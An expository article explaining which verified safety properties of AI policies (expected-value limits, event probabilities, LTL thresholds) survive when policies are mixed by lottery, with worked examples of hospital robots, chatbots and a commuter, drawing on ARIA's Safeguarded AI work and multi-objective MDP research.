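# Which safety properties survive when individually verified AI policies are mixed

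## What it means to mix verified policies

A *policy* is a rule that tells an AI system what to do given what has happened so far. Engineers can sometimes prove that a policy has a specific safety property, such as causing an accident in at most 2% of its runs. When the people affected disagree about which of several verified policies to use, one option is a lottery that picks one policy at random, with agreed odds, and runs it. The lottery keeps some of the safety properties that all its policies share, but it can lose others even when every proof is sound.

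### A policy and its certificate

In an example with invented figures, a robot carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. It can take the main corridor or the service lift. The corridor is crowded on 30% of trips, and pushing through a crowd ends in a collision 6% of the time; an empty corridor is harmless. In the lift, the doors hit somebody on 1% of trips, and the lift gets stuck on another 5%.

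A description of this kind is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states (such as pharmacy, crowded corridor, lift and ward), the actions available to the system in each state, and the probability of each state that may follow an action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. One trip from start to finish is an *episode*, and its sequence of states and actions is a *run*. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) gives the standard formal definitions, using "strategy" for policy and "play" for run.

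A policy and a starting state together determine the probability of every run of the MDP. Under "always take the corridor", 70% of trips have an empty corridor and end in a delivery, 28.2% have a crowd and end in a delivery, and 1.8% have a crowd and end in a collision. Under "always take the lift", 94% of trips end in a delivery, 5% in a stuck lift and 1% in a collision.

Now suppose that the hospital tolerates collisions on at most 2% of trips. Both policies comply, and a proof that they do is a *certificate*. Here the proof for the corridor is a single multiplication, 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018. For serious systems it is much harder, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe what such a proof has to contain. Their framework has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *specification* of which effects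 are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which produces the certificate. In the formal version the specification is a function ψ(π, m) that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For the robot, m is the MDP above, ψ is the probability of a collision, and the permitted range runs from 0 to 0.02. (The framework also admits weaker guarantees than a full proof, such as a statistical estimate that converges as computation grows.)

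So a certificate applies only to a specific policy, world model and specification. Nobody can apply it to another hospital without checking that the corridors there are as empty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on how much an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

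One objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems right, though an explicit assumption can still be false.

### How a bargain can end in a lottery

Human judgment enters through the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want the acceptable level of risk to be set, ideally, by collective deliberation, but people do not always agree after deliberating.

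One funder of work on this problem is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body with a £59 million programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Its October 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £3.4 million for research on the programme's social side, including "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances are irreconcilable. The suggested approaches included mapping the Pareto frontier (the options where no party can do better without another doing worse) and finding a policy that implements the bargain. Six teams share the work, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

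The programme has since changed direction. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and that an early international consensus on letting powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning specialised models to tools for formal verification, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. The plan still includes bargaining over specifications.

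A bargain may end in a lottery because a lottery can satisfy people whom no single option satisfies. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), an ARIA-supported study, gives a small example. Three stakeholders score three candidate systems between 0 and 1, and each stakeholder has a minimum acceptable score.

| Stakeholder | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Minimum | Lottery with odds of 25%, 60% and 15% |
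|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each of the three systems is vetoed by at least one party, but every party accepts the lottery in the last column. Simple lotteries are enough to reach such compromises. Main and Randour prove that when parties care about d expected values in an MDP, all of them finite, a lottery over at most d + 1 non-random policies can reproduce any combination of values that any policy achieves.

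As Teh and Goldberg (2026) point out in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, developers who run A/B tests already mix policies when they send each conversation with a chatbot to a randomly chosen version. A lottery cannot always settle a disagreement, because sometimes no odds satisfy everyone. For that case, Teh and Goldberg look for a lottery that keeps the violations small. In a companion paper, *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026), they look for the lottery that the fewest stakeholders reject.

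All of this assumes that stakeholders judge a lottery by its expected score. Choo and colleagues take the assumption from standard utility theory, and it is natural for complaints about average performance. But they also mention compliance teams that insist on a hard constraint, such as that the system never do a certain thing. A good average does not guarantee this, so the last column of the table does not address their demand.

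### The lottery as a weighted sum

From here on, a *lottery* is a random choice of one policy, made once at the start of an episode and kept to its end. The policies it may select are its *components*. Component i has a weight wᵢ, which is the probability of selecting it, and the weights sum to one. If component i by itself produces the probability distribution Pᵢ over runs, then the lottery produces

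P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ.

In the hospital, with 30% of the weight on the corridor policy and 70% on the lift policy, the probability of a collision in a crowd is 0.3 × 1.8% = 0.54% and the probability of a collision at the lift doors is 0.7 × 1% = 0.7%, for a total of 1.24%.

The probability of a given run is a sum over the components, where each term is the probability that the draw selects component i times the probability of that run *given that selection*. The formula replaces the second factor with Pᵢ, which is valid only if the selection carries no information about the environment and the system then follows component i throughout the run. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which studies two parties bargaining over the policy of one machine, explicitly assumes both conditions. The machine stores some random numbers that can affect the environment only through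 its actions, and it uses them to choose a policy "once and for all" before it receives any input.

Without independence, a mixture can break the hospital's limit even though each policy, used on all trips, would keep within it. Suppose the hospital skips the random draw and sends the robot along the corridor during visiting hours, which account for 30% of trips, and by lift the rest of the time. The shares are still 30% and 70%. But visiting hours are when the corridor is crowded, so every corridor trip now meets a crowd, and 6% of these trips end in a collision. The overall collision rate is 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.5%, which is above the limit.

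The result of the draw must not leak into the environment either. If a screen on the robot showed its route in advance and visitors reacted, the corridor policy would no longer meet crowds at the rate for which it was certified. The system must also keep the policy it draws, because redrawing at every step can produce runs that no component policy would produce on its own.

A lottery in this sense is itself a policy that starts by drawing a random number, so a verifier could check it directly. But verification takes a lot of work, and the weights may change with every round of bargaining. It would be much easier to verify each component once and let the parties negotiate the weights afterwards, though whether they can do so depends on the property.

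A property *survives mixing* if every lottery whose components all have the property also has it, for any number of components and any weights. A single counterexample therefore shows that a property does not survive. The converse holds if, whenever a lottery has the property, each component with positive weight has it too. A property can meet either condition without meeting the other. Survival matters to a developer who holds certificates for the components and wants to release the lottery. The converse matters to an auditor who has measured only the released system, and to a patient who wants to know about the one policy drawn for this trip.

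Ammann observes that anyone who relies on somebody else's proof needs good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question. The hospital deploys the lottery, but the certificates cover only the corridor policy and the lift policy. To rely on those certificates, the hospital needs a proof that the properties they certify survive the mixing.

### One world model for all certificates

The claim that a property survives mixing also applies to only one model of the world at a time. Suppose that two firms supply the hospital's policies. The first firm verifies the corridor policy in a model where crowds block the corridor on 30% of trips and worn lift doors hit somebody on 4% of trips. The second firm verifies the lift policy in a model where crowds block the corridor on 60% of trips and the lift doors are in good repair, hitting somebody on 1% of trips. The hospital then gives each policy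 half the weight. The collision rates are as follows.

| World model | Corridor policy | Lift policy | Lottery with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm's | 1.8% (certified) | 4% | 2.9% |
| Second firm's | 3.6% | 1% (certified) | 2.3% |

Both certificates are correct and meet the 2% limit, but the lottery breaks the limit in both models. Averaging the two certified figures gives 1.4%, which is below the limit, though it is not the collision rate in either model. In each model, one of the components is already unsafe on its own, so mixing does not cause the problem, although nobody could tell that from the two certificates alone.

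Each policy must also be verified for the state in which the mixture starts. Main and Randour write the mixture formula for a single fixed starting state. If the first firm verified its policy only for a robot with a full battery, its certificate does not cover a trip that begins at half charge, whatever the second firm has proved about the lift.

Better record-keeping can't fix this when the parties disagree about the facts. In Critch's setting, two nations (or a couple with a domestic robot) hold different beliefs about how the environment works, and each judges the machine's policy by its own model. The mixture formula still holds within each model, so each party can work out what the lottery means under its own beliefs, but neither can rely on the other's certificate. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the difficulty by assuming that people want different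 things but share one MDP.

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows parties who cannot settle on one model to agree on a set of models that includes each party's preferred one. If every component policy has a property in every model of the set, and the property survives mixing, then the lottery also has it in every model, because the argument applies to each model separately. However, each policy must pass in the other side's pessimistic model as well as its own, and neither policy in the two-firm example would.

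Once the policies share a common model, the form of the safety property still has to be specified. Some properties cap an average, such as a chatbot's rate of harmful replies, or set a minimum probability of reaching a goal. Others forbid an event outright, and then it can matter whether "never" includes runs that have probability zero. Limits borrowed from finance restrict the variance of losses, or the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, known as CVaR or expected shortfall. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, can express the requirement that a system give warning before handing control to a human. Engineers also learn some guarantees from data, and these hold only with a stated level of statistical confidence.

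## Limits on average rates in a lottery over two chatbots

A lottery preserves limits on averages more easily than any other kind of safety property. Teh and Goldberg illustrate such limits with a developer who has two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version gives a harmful reply to 0.9% of risky prompts but refuses only 3% of harmless requests. A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies, so it rejects the permissive version. A customer rejects the cautious version because they accept at most 10% refusals.

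The developer can instead draw a version at random for each conversation, so that each conversation is one episode. If w is the weight on the cautious version, the lottery has these rates, in per cent:

harmful replies = 0.1w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.8w

refusals = 15w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 12w

A weight of 55% gives 0.46% harmful replies and 9.6% refusals, which both the safety team and the customer accept. The safety team's limit requires 0.9 − 0.8w ≤ 0.5, so the weight w must be at least 1/2. The customer's limit requires 3 + 12w ≤ 10, so w must be at most 7/12. The lottery therefore meets both limits exactly when w is between 50% and about 58.3%.

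### Why a shared limit survives

Let X be any number that an evaluator can compute from a run, such as the count of harmful replies, and let Eᵢ[X] be its expected value under component i. The lottery's distribution over runs is a weighted sum of the components' distributions, so its expected value is

E[X] = w₁E₁[X] + … + wₙEₙ[X].

If Eᵢ[X] ≤ c for every component, then E[X] ≤ w₁c + … + wₙc = c, because the weights sum to one.

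This completes the proof that a limit on an average survives mixing. The same argument covers lower limits, and any number of limits at once, since it applies to each separately. If both chatbots had met the safety team's limit, the parties could have renegotiated the weights every week without anyone having to verify anything again.

"Harmful replies per risky prompt" is a ratio of two averages, so the lottery's rate also depends on how many risky prompts each version receives. Suppose users write three risky prompts per conversation with the permissive version, because they find it obliging, and one with the cautious version. At equal weights, the lottery then gives harmful replies to 0.7% of risky prompts instead of 0.5%. The safety team would require a weight of at least 75% for the cautious version, which the customer rejects, so no compromise remains. But if both versions meet a limit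 on this rate, the lottery still meets it too. If H is the number of harmful replies and R the number of risky prompts, capping the ratio E[H]/E[R] at c is the same as requiring E[H − cR] ≤ 0, which is an ordinary limit on an average.

The converse fails. In the original example, the 55% lottery meets both limits, but neither component meets both. An auditor who has measured only the lottery can still infer that each limit is met by at least one component, since an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. If X is never negative, a component's average is also at most the lottery's average divided by the component's weight. For example, if the lottery's measured rate is 0.46% and the permissive version's weight is 45%, the permissive version's rate is at most 1.02%. For a component with a weight of 1%, the bound is a much weaker 46%. Whether each component should also have to pass by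 itself is a policy question.

### Stakeholders who answer only yes or no

Now suppose a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%. This requires 0.9 − 0.8w ≤ 0.3, so the cautious version needs a weight of at least 3/4. The customer allows at most 7/12, so no lottery over the two versions satisfies both the regulator and the customer.

Anyone who knows the rates and the limits can see this at once, but developers often don't know them. Customers may keep their test data private, and a regulator's standard may exist only as legal text. These parties can still evaluate a proposed lottery and accept or reject it. Choo and colleagues study how many such evaluations a developer needs to find a lottery that everyone accepts, or to establish that none exists.

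Their method identifies a stakeholder's requirement by finding the mixtures at which the stakeholder switches between rejecting and accepting. In their example with three systems, the second stakeholder gives the systems scores of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 and wants an expected score of at least 0.7. The developer knows none of these numbers. It first proposes each system alone and learns that the stakeholder accepts only System 2. It then proposes mixtures of Systems 1 and 2, halving the range of possible weights with each answer, and finds that the answer changes when System 2 has a weight of 5/8. For mixtures of Systems 3 and 2, the answer changes when System 2 has a weight of 2/5.

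If all lotteries over three systems are drawn as a triangle, these two points determine a straight line through it, with the acceptable lotteries on one side. The stakeholder accepts a lottery exactly when 1.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ 1, where x₂ and x₃ are the weights of Systems 2 and 3. For the compromise with odds of 25%, 60% and 15% on Systems 1, 2 and 3, the left side is 1.05, so the stakeholder accepts it.

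The search finds the exact switching points because all scores and minimums in the example are multiples of 0.1, which makes each point a fraction with a denominator of at most 10. Two different such fractions are at least 1/100 apart, so a short enough interval contains only one of them. Eight questions are enough for each of the two searches, so with the three opening questions the developer learns the whole requirement in 19. Some assumption about precision is necessary, because two stakeholders might agree on only a single weight, and a finite number of yes-or-no answers cannot identify an arbitrary real number.

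In general, the number of questions needed to learn one stakeholder's requirement grows in proportion to the number of systems and to the logarithm of the precision. Making the scores ten times finer adds only about seven questions to each search. With many stakeholders, the developer computes a lottery that meets all the requirements learned so far and proposes it to the others. If someone rejects it, the developer learns that person's full requirement and tries again. In the worst case, the amount of checking grows with the square of the number of stakeholders.

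A randomized version samples small groups of stakeholders and gives those who reject a proposal a higher chance of selection in later rounds. With few systems and very many stakeholders, the developer can expect to learn only a small fraction of the requirements in full. But a method that is always correct must ask every stakeholder at least once before approving a lottery, because anyone left out might reject everything.

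If the requirements contradict each other, the procedure ends with a certificate of infeasibility, a proof that no lottery over the available systems satisfies everyone. Choo and colleagues conclude that the developer should then stop searching and change the set of systems, for example by adding a safer operating mode. The developer can also, without asking further questions, identify a group of stakeholders, no larger than the number of systems, whose requirements conflict. For the two chatbots, this group is the regulator and the customer, so asking the safety team to relax its limit would not help.

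A lottery can be acceptable to everyone even if it includes a version that one of the parties would reject. Suppose the developer builds a third chatbot with 0.4% harmful replies and 6% refusals. The regulator would reject this chatbot if it were deployed alone. But a lottery that picks it 60% of the time and the cautious version 40% of the time averages 0.28% harmful replies and 9.6% refusals, which all three parties accept.

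### Choosing a lottery that somebody rejects

Until that third version exists, the developer still has to run some lottery over the first two. Minimizing the number of rejections, as Teh and Goldberg do in their companion paper, leaves many weights to choose from. Only the regulator rejects weights between 1/2 and 7/12 on the cautious version, and only the customer rejects weights of 3/4 or more. Weights of 75% and 100% therefore tie at one rejection each, although the refusal rate is 12% at the first and 15% at the second.

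Teh and Goldberg distinguish such lotteries by measuring how badly each requirement fails. Percentage points are not a suitable unit, because exceeding the limit on harmful replies by a tenth of a point may be far worse than exceeding the limit on refusals by the same amount. Yes-or-no answers do not determine a unit either, because every answer would stay the same if a stakeholder multiplied all scores and the minimum by the same positive number.

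Teh and Goldberg therefore measure distance in the space of lotteries. For a stakeholder with scores u, a minimum τ and an expected score U(x) for lottery x, the violation is

v(x) = max{0, τ − U(x)} / ‖u − ū‖.

Here ū is the stakeholder's average score over the available systems, and ‖u − ū‖ is the square root of the sum of the scores' squared differences from ū. Multiplying all scores and the minimum by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves v unchanged. v is the distance from the rejected lottery to the boundary where the stakeholder's answer changes. With two systems, it is √2 times the gap between the lottery's weight on one system and the nearest acceptable weight.

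The developer then minimizes a power mean of the violations, calculated by raising each violation to the power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. For p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest violation. In a synthetic example by Teh and Goldberg, moving from p = 1 to the limit of infinite p reduced the largest violation from 0.391 to 0.225 but raised the average from 0.047 to 0.066.

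For the chatbots, all weights between 7/12 and 3/4 tie when p = 1, because any step towards the regulator's range is an equal step away from the customer's. Every larger p selects the midpoint, 2/3. The regulator and the customer both reject that lottery, so the two rules give different advice:

| Rule | Weight on cautious version | Harmful replies | Refusals | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
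| Fewest rejections, first option | 50% to 58.3% | 0.43% to 0.5% | 9% to 10% | Regulator |
| Fewest rejections, second option | 75% to 100% | 0.1% to 0.3% | 12% to 15% | Customer |
| Smallest violations, p above 1 | 66.7% | 0.37% | 11% | Regulator and customer |
| Regulator's cap as a constraint, then smallest violations | 75% | 0.3% | 12% | Customer |

The distance rule has its own weakness because nobody chooses how it weighs harmful replies against refusals. Between the permissive and the cautious version, harmful replies fall by 0.8 points and refusals rise by 12, so the rule gives one excess point of harmful replies the same weight as 15 excess points of refusals. That ratio depends on which versions the developer happened to build, and it would change if the permissive version refused more often. The method can give some stakeholders more weight than others, but then somebody has to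 decide how much more.

Teh and Goldberg write that developers should treat requirements that allow no exceptions as constraints on the lottery, not as part of this trade-off. If the regulator's cap is law, the last row of the table is therefore the appropriate one.

Another reason to treat such requirements separately is technical. Yes-or-no answers determine the size of a violation for most stakeholders, but not for one who accepts at least one system, accepts none with a margin, and rejects at least two. A compliance team that tolerates no chance of a certain act is one example. Suppose three systems commit the act at rates of 0%, 0.1% and 5%. The team rejects every lottery that gives any weight to the second or third system, so its answers never show that 5% is worse than 0.1%. Teh and Goldberg plan for the largest violation consistent with the answers. They prove that no other method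 based on such answers can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Once the developer gives up on unanimity, it no longer has to consult every stakeholder. The companion paper shows that for a given error, measured as a share of all stakeholders, the required size of a random sample does not grow with the population. In simulations with 500 stakeholders and three systems, a lottery based on 120 randomly chosen stakeholders had, on average, fewer than 10 more rejections than the best possible lottery. A developer who always consults the same teams and large customers has no such guarantee. In the worst case, everyone else rejects the resulting lottery, even though another lottery would have satisfied all of them.

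### When the expected score is the wrong test

The assumption that stakeholders judge a lottery by its expected score follows from the linearity of expected values when the demand is a cap on an average rate, but it is a real restriction for other demands. In an appendix, Teh and Goldberg say they do not claim that all people or institutions judge lotteries this way. They use only a geometric consequence of the assumption, that each stakeholder's acceptable lotteries lie on one side of a flat boundary. Where that is false, they regard their results as a baseline, like linear models in statistics.

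The assumption fails for the two chatbots if a single hospital imposes both the 0.5% limit on harmful replies and the 10% limit on refusals. The hospital rejects each version alone but accepts the 55% lottery. A stakeholder who judges by one expected score could never do this, because a weighted average of failing scores also fails. A developer who followed the procedure of Choo and colleagues would ask the hospital about each version alone and wrongly conclude from the two rejections that no lottery could satisfy it. The developer can avoid this error by asking for a separate answer on each limit. Teh and Goldberg also suggest extending the model so that one stakeholder can have several boundaries.

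The answers may also be unreliable. If errors are independent, the developer can repeat each question and take the majority answer. Repetition does not help if a stakeholder answers strategically or a reviewer makes the same mistake each time near the limit. Answers are most likely to be exact when they come from an automated test with a fixed pass mark.

A stakeholder who accepts either version alone but rejects the mixture is a harder case. A school might be content with either the cautious chatbot or the permissive one, yet insist that all its pupils get the same one. Limits on averages cannot express that demand, because every lottery over the two versions meets any limit that both versions meet. The companion paper explicitly excludes stakeholders whose acceptance depends on variance, and the model also does not cover requirements on the worst few per cent of outcomes.

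## Probabilities of reaching a goal in a commuter's choice of route

Many safety requirements limit the probability of an event, such as a robot reaching the ward or a machine overheating. Main and Randour give an example that combines such a requirement with a limit on an average. During a rail strike, a commuter wants a high probability of arriving at work within 40 minutes and also a low average travel time. Cycling always takes 30 minutes. Trying to catch a train takes 5 minutes and succeeds with probability 1/4, and the ride then takes another 5 minutes. If the attempt fails, the commuter is still at home with the same two options.

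A *pure* policy makes no random choices, so here it can only set how many times to try the train before cycling. A commuter who catches a train on attempt k arrives after 5k + 5 minutes, which is on time up to the seventh attempt. Cycling after k failed attempts takes 5k + 30 minutes in total, which is on time only if k is at most 2.

A commuter who never gives up on the train needs four attempts on average, so the average journey takes 5 × 4 + 5 = 25 minutes. After k failures, a commuter who gives up takes exactly 30 more minutes, while one who keeps trying takes 25 more on average. The first k attempts all fail with probability (3/4)ᵏ, so giving up after k failures raises the average journey time to 25 + 5 × (3/4)ᵏ minutes.

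| Pure policy | Probability of arriving on time | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle at once | 100% | 30 |
| One attempt, then cycle | 100% | 28.75 |
| Two attempts, then cycle | 100% | 27.81 |
| Three attempts, then cycle | 57.8% | 27.11 |
| Four attempts, then cycle | 68.4% | 26.58 |
| Five attempts, then cycle | 76.3% | 26.19 |
| Always the train | 86.7% | 25 |

Suppose the commuter wants to be on time with a probability above 90% and to take less than 27 minutes on average. Policies with at most two attempts are too slow on average. Policies with three or more attempts have at most an 86.7% probability of being on time, because after three failures the commuter can be on time only by catching a train by the seventh attempt. So no pure policy meets both limits.

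A lottery between "two attempts, then cycle" and "always the train" meets both goals. With equal weights, the commuter is on time with probability 93.3% and takes 26.4 minutes on average. Any weight on the train policy from 29% to 74% works. Main and Randour (2024) use a stricter on-time target of 95% in the slides for their talk *A Single Dice Roll to Satisfy All Goals*. That target lowers the upper end of the range to about 37%.

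### Events that depend only on the run

The 93.3% is the plain average of 100% and 86.7%. The same holds for any event that an observer could, in principle, recognize from the complete run. Such an event E is a set of runs, and since the lottery's distribution is a weighted sum of the components' distributions,

P(E) = w₁P₁(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E).

The probability of an event E is the average of a number that is 1 on runs in E and 0 on all others. If every policy meets the same upper or lower limit on this probability, the mixture does too, as with any other limit on an average. E can depend on the order in which things happen, the total time, or what happens in an endless run, as long as the run alone determines whether E occurred.

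So a minimum probability of reaching a goal survives mixing, and so does a maximum probability of entering a bad state. Engineers can check both with PRISM, a software tool that verifies probabilistic models. PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* explains how to test whether *every* policy in an MDP keeps the probability of an error below 1%. If every policy does, so does every lottery, because a lottery is itself a policy. Users can also test whether *some* policy keeps the probability of one error below 1% and that of a second error below 2%. If two teams find different policies that meet both limits, any lottery over the two policies also meets them, provided the teams used the same model and starting state.

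*Linear-time temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for more complicated events. Its formulas describe how a single run unfolds, using operators such as G ("at every moment from now on") and F ("now or at some later moment"). Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the example of a server that should eventually answer every request from a client. In LTL this is

G(request → F response).

In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) consider a server with two clients, where a policy that serves one client more reliably may serve the other less reliably. The formula requires every request from a client to eventually get a response. If each of several policies satisfies it with probability at least 95% for the first client and at least 90% for the second, every lottery over those policies does too.

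This works for any LTL formula with a probability threshold in front, because each run either satisfies the formula or does not. It does not work for formulas with probabilities inside them, because their truth depends on the policy as well as the run.

A probability bound that survives mixing is also useful when one verified system controls another. Engineers can prove that if a planner's instructions have property φ₁ with probability at least r₁, then the machine that follows them has property φ₂ with probability at least r₂. Etessami and colleagues describe how to chain such statements, so that each part needs only its own proof. If several planners all give φ₁ a probability of at least r₁, so does a lottery over them. The proof about the machine therefore still applies, whatever the planners' weights in the lottery.

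### The trade-off curve

Another example from Etessami and colleagues has two goals and one choice among three actions. The first action reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal 2. The second reaches goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches goal 1. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5.

If one party demands a probability of at least 0.3 for goal 1 and another demands at least 0.6 for goal 2, no single action satisfies both. A lottery that picks the second action 40% of the time and the third 60% of the time satisfies both, reaching goal 1 with probability 0.30 and goal 2 with probability 0.62. On a chart with one goal's probability on each axis, the three actions are points, and the lotteries fill the triangle between them. The triangle's upper right edge is the Pareto frontier, here called the *Pareto curve*.

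In their lecture slides *Multi-objective Verification of MDPs*, Quatmann and Katoen prove in the same way that the set of achievable combinations of probabilities is convex, meaning that every combination on the straight line between two achievable ones is also achievable. A policy achieves such a combination by flipping a suitably weighted coin at the start and then following one of the two corresponding policies.

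The example also shows that a demand joined by "or" may not survive mixing. Etessami and colleagues allow queries that combine several probability thresholds with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a specification requires a policy to reach goal 1 with probability at least 0.6 *or* goal 2 with probability at least 0.8. The first and second actions each comply, but a lottery that gives them equal weights reaches the goals with probabilities of only 0.3 and 0.4, so it meets neither alternative. Mixing policies is safe under such a demand only if they all meet the same alternative. A certificate should therefore record which alternative the policy meets.

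For larger problems, Etessami and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an MDP, a list of LTL formulas and a threshold for each, and either finds a policy that meets all the thresholds or shows that none exists. It first records in each state how far each formula has progressed. Satisfying a set of formulas then reduces to reaching certain target states, from which a known policy satisfies the whole set with probability one.

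The algorithm then treats a policy as a flow through the MDP. The unknowns are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. In each state other than the targets, expected departures must equal expected arrivals, counting the start as an arrival. The probability of reaching a target is the flow into it, so each threshold is a linear inequality, and standard linear programming solves the system. In each state, the policy then chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the expected departures.

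The running time grows polynomially with the size of the MDP but, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states in which the Pareto curve for just two goals has a number of corners that grows faster than any polynomial in n. Computing the exact curve, which was one of ARIA's suggestions for bargaining, can therefore be impractical. But the algorithm can efficiently approximate the curve to any chosen relative precision. At a precision of 1%, the approximate curve contains, for every achievable combination, a point that falls short of it by a factor of at most 1.01 on each goal.

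### How many policies a lottery needs

The policies this algorithm finds may randomize many times during a run. Main and Randour prove that, for d objectives, one random choice at the start among at most d + 1 pure policies is enough. Their theorem establishes which combinations of values are possible but doesn't give a way to compute the policies. It applies to many objectives besides the probabilities of LTL formulas, including average costs and sums that give less weight to later rewards. The version they published in 2026 also covers systems that observe only part of the state. The exact result requires every objective to have a finite expected value under every policy, which is always true of probabilities.

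The proof starts from the fact that randomizing doesn't help with a single objective. A random policy's expected value is an average over pure policies, and some pure policy must do at least as well as the average. The same is true of several objectives if they are ranked so that each matters only to break ties in the ones before it. For example, a commuter who cares first about punctuality, and about speed only to break ties, should try the train twice and then cycle.

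Suppose a random policy achieved a combination of values well outside the region that lotteries over pure policies can reach. That region is convex, so a flat boundary could separate it from the new point, which means that the random policy would score higher than every pure policy on some weighted sum of the objectives. But a weighted sum is a single objective, and for any single objective some pure policy is at least as good as the random one, so no such random policy can exist. Points at the edge of the region need a finer argument, for which Main and Randour use the result about objectives with strict priorities.

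The number d + 1 comes from geometry. In a plane, any point inside a polygon also lies in a triangle formed by three of the polygon's corners, and in d dimensions, d + 1 corners are enough. If the parties only set minimum values, the developer can move the point outwards to the edge of the region, where d policies are enough. The commuter has two limits, and a lottery over two policies meets them.

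The bound does not guarantee that each of those few policies is safe. A developer might replace one random policy that meets every limit with an equivalent lottery and find that each component breaks one of the limits, as both components of the commuter's lottery do.

An exact match can fail when expected values may be infinite. *The Many Faces of Strategy Complexity* (Main, 2025) describes a closed room with a button. Each press adds a coin, and the player collects the coins by leaving, which ends the game. A player who never leaves gets nothing, so every pure policy yields a finite number of coins. But a player can randomize over infinitely many policies, leaving with 1 coin with probability 1/2, 2 coins with probability 1/4, 4 coins with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds half a coin to the expected value, so the total is infinite. No lottery over finitely many pure policies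 can equal that, although for any finite target, some such lottery exceeds it.

Main and Randour prove that if each expected value is well defined, even if infinite, a lottery over at most d + 1 pure policies can still come as close as desired to every finite value and exceed any chosen number where the value is infinite. Their theorems do not apply to quantities such as a running total of gains and losses that may drift to plus infinity on some runs and minus infinity on others, because such a total may have no expected value.

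### Replacing the initial draw with choices at each step

A developer may prefer a system that randomizes at each step, so that it doesn't have to store an initial draw. Game theorists call this a *behavioural strategy*, and they call a single initial draw among pure policies a *mixed strategy*. *Kuhn's theorem*, which Harold Kuhn published in 1953, states that each kind can reproduce the other's distribution over runs, as long as the policy remembers everything it has observed and done.

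To imitate a lottery in this way, a policy has to keep track of how likely it is that the lottery would have drawn each component, given the actions so far. Let qᵢ(h) be the product of the probabilities with which component i would have chosen the actions in the history h. After h, the weight of component i is

wᵢ(h) = wᵢqᵢ(h) / (w₁q₁(h) + … + wₙqₙ(h)).

The policy then takes each action with a probability equal to the weighted average of the components' probabilities for it. This follows from Bayes' rule, where the environment's probabilities cancel out because they are the same for every component.

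For example, a lottery might put equal weights on two commuting policies. At each opportunity, the keen policy tries the train with probability 90% and the reluctant policy with probability 30%, and each cycles otherwise. A policy that imitates the lottery makes its first two choices as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice, after one failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the keen policy | 50% | 75% |
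| Weight of the reluctant policy | 50% | 25% |
| Probability of trying the train | 60% | 75% |

The keen policy is three times as likely as the reluctant one to try the train, so after one attempt it has three times the weight. If that attempt fails, the probability of choosing the train again is 0.75, so the probability of choosing it at both opportunities is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. The lottery gives the same figure, (0.9² + 0.3²)/2. Redrawing between the policies with fixed equal weights would give only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

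The commuter's original lottery is even easier to imitate. Both of its components try the train twice, so a policy that imitates it needs no random choice until the second failure. It then flips a coin and either cycles or keeps trying the train until one comes. Main and Randour state that a policy with d objectives never needs to randomize more than d times in a run.

The history matters here too, because the commuter flips the coin only after the second failure. A commuter who chose the train with the same probability at every opportunity could not meet both limits, because whenever the average time was below 27 minutes, the probability of arriving on time would be at most 86.7%.

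Since the lottery and its imitation produce the same distribution over runs, any probability threshold that holds for one holds for the other, and a developer can deploy whichever is more convenient. However, they can need very different amounts of memory. A lottery over the keen and reluctant policies only needs to store which one it drew. A policy that imitates it by randomizing only its actions must keep an unbounded count of failed attempts, because the probability of trying the train changes after each one, reaching 84% at the third choice and then approaching 90%.

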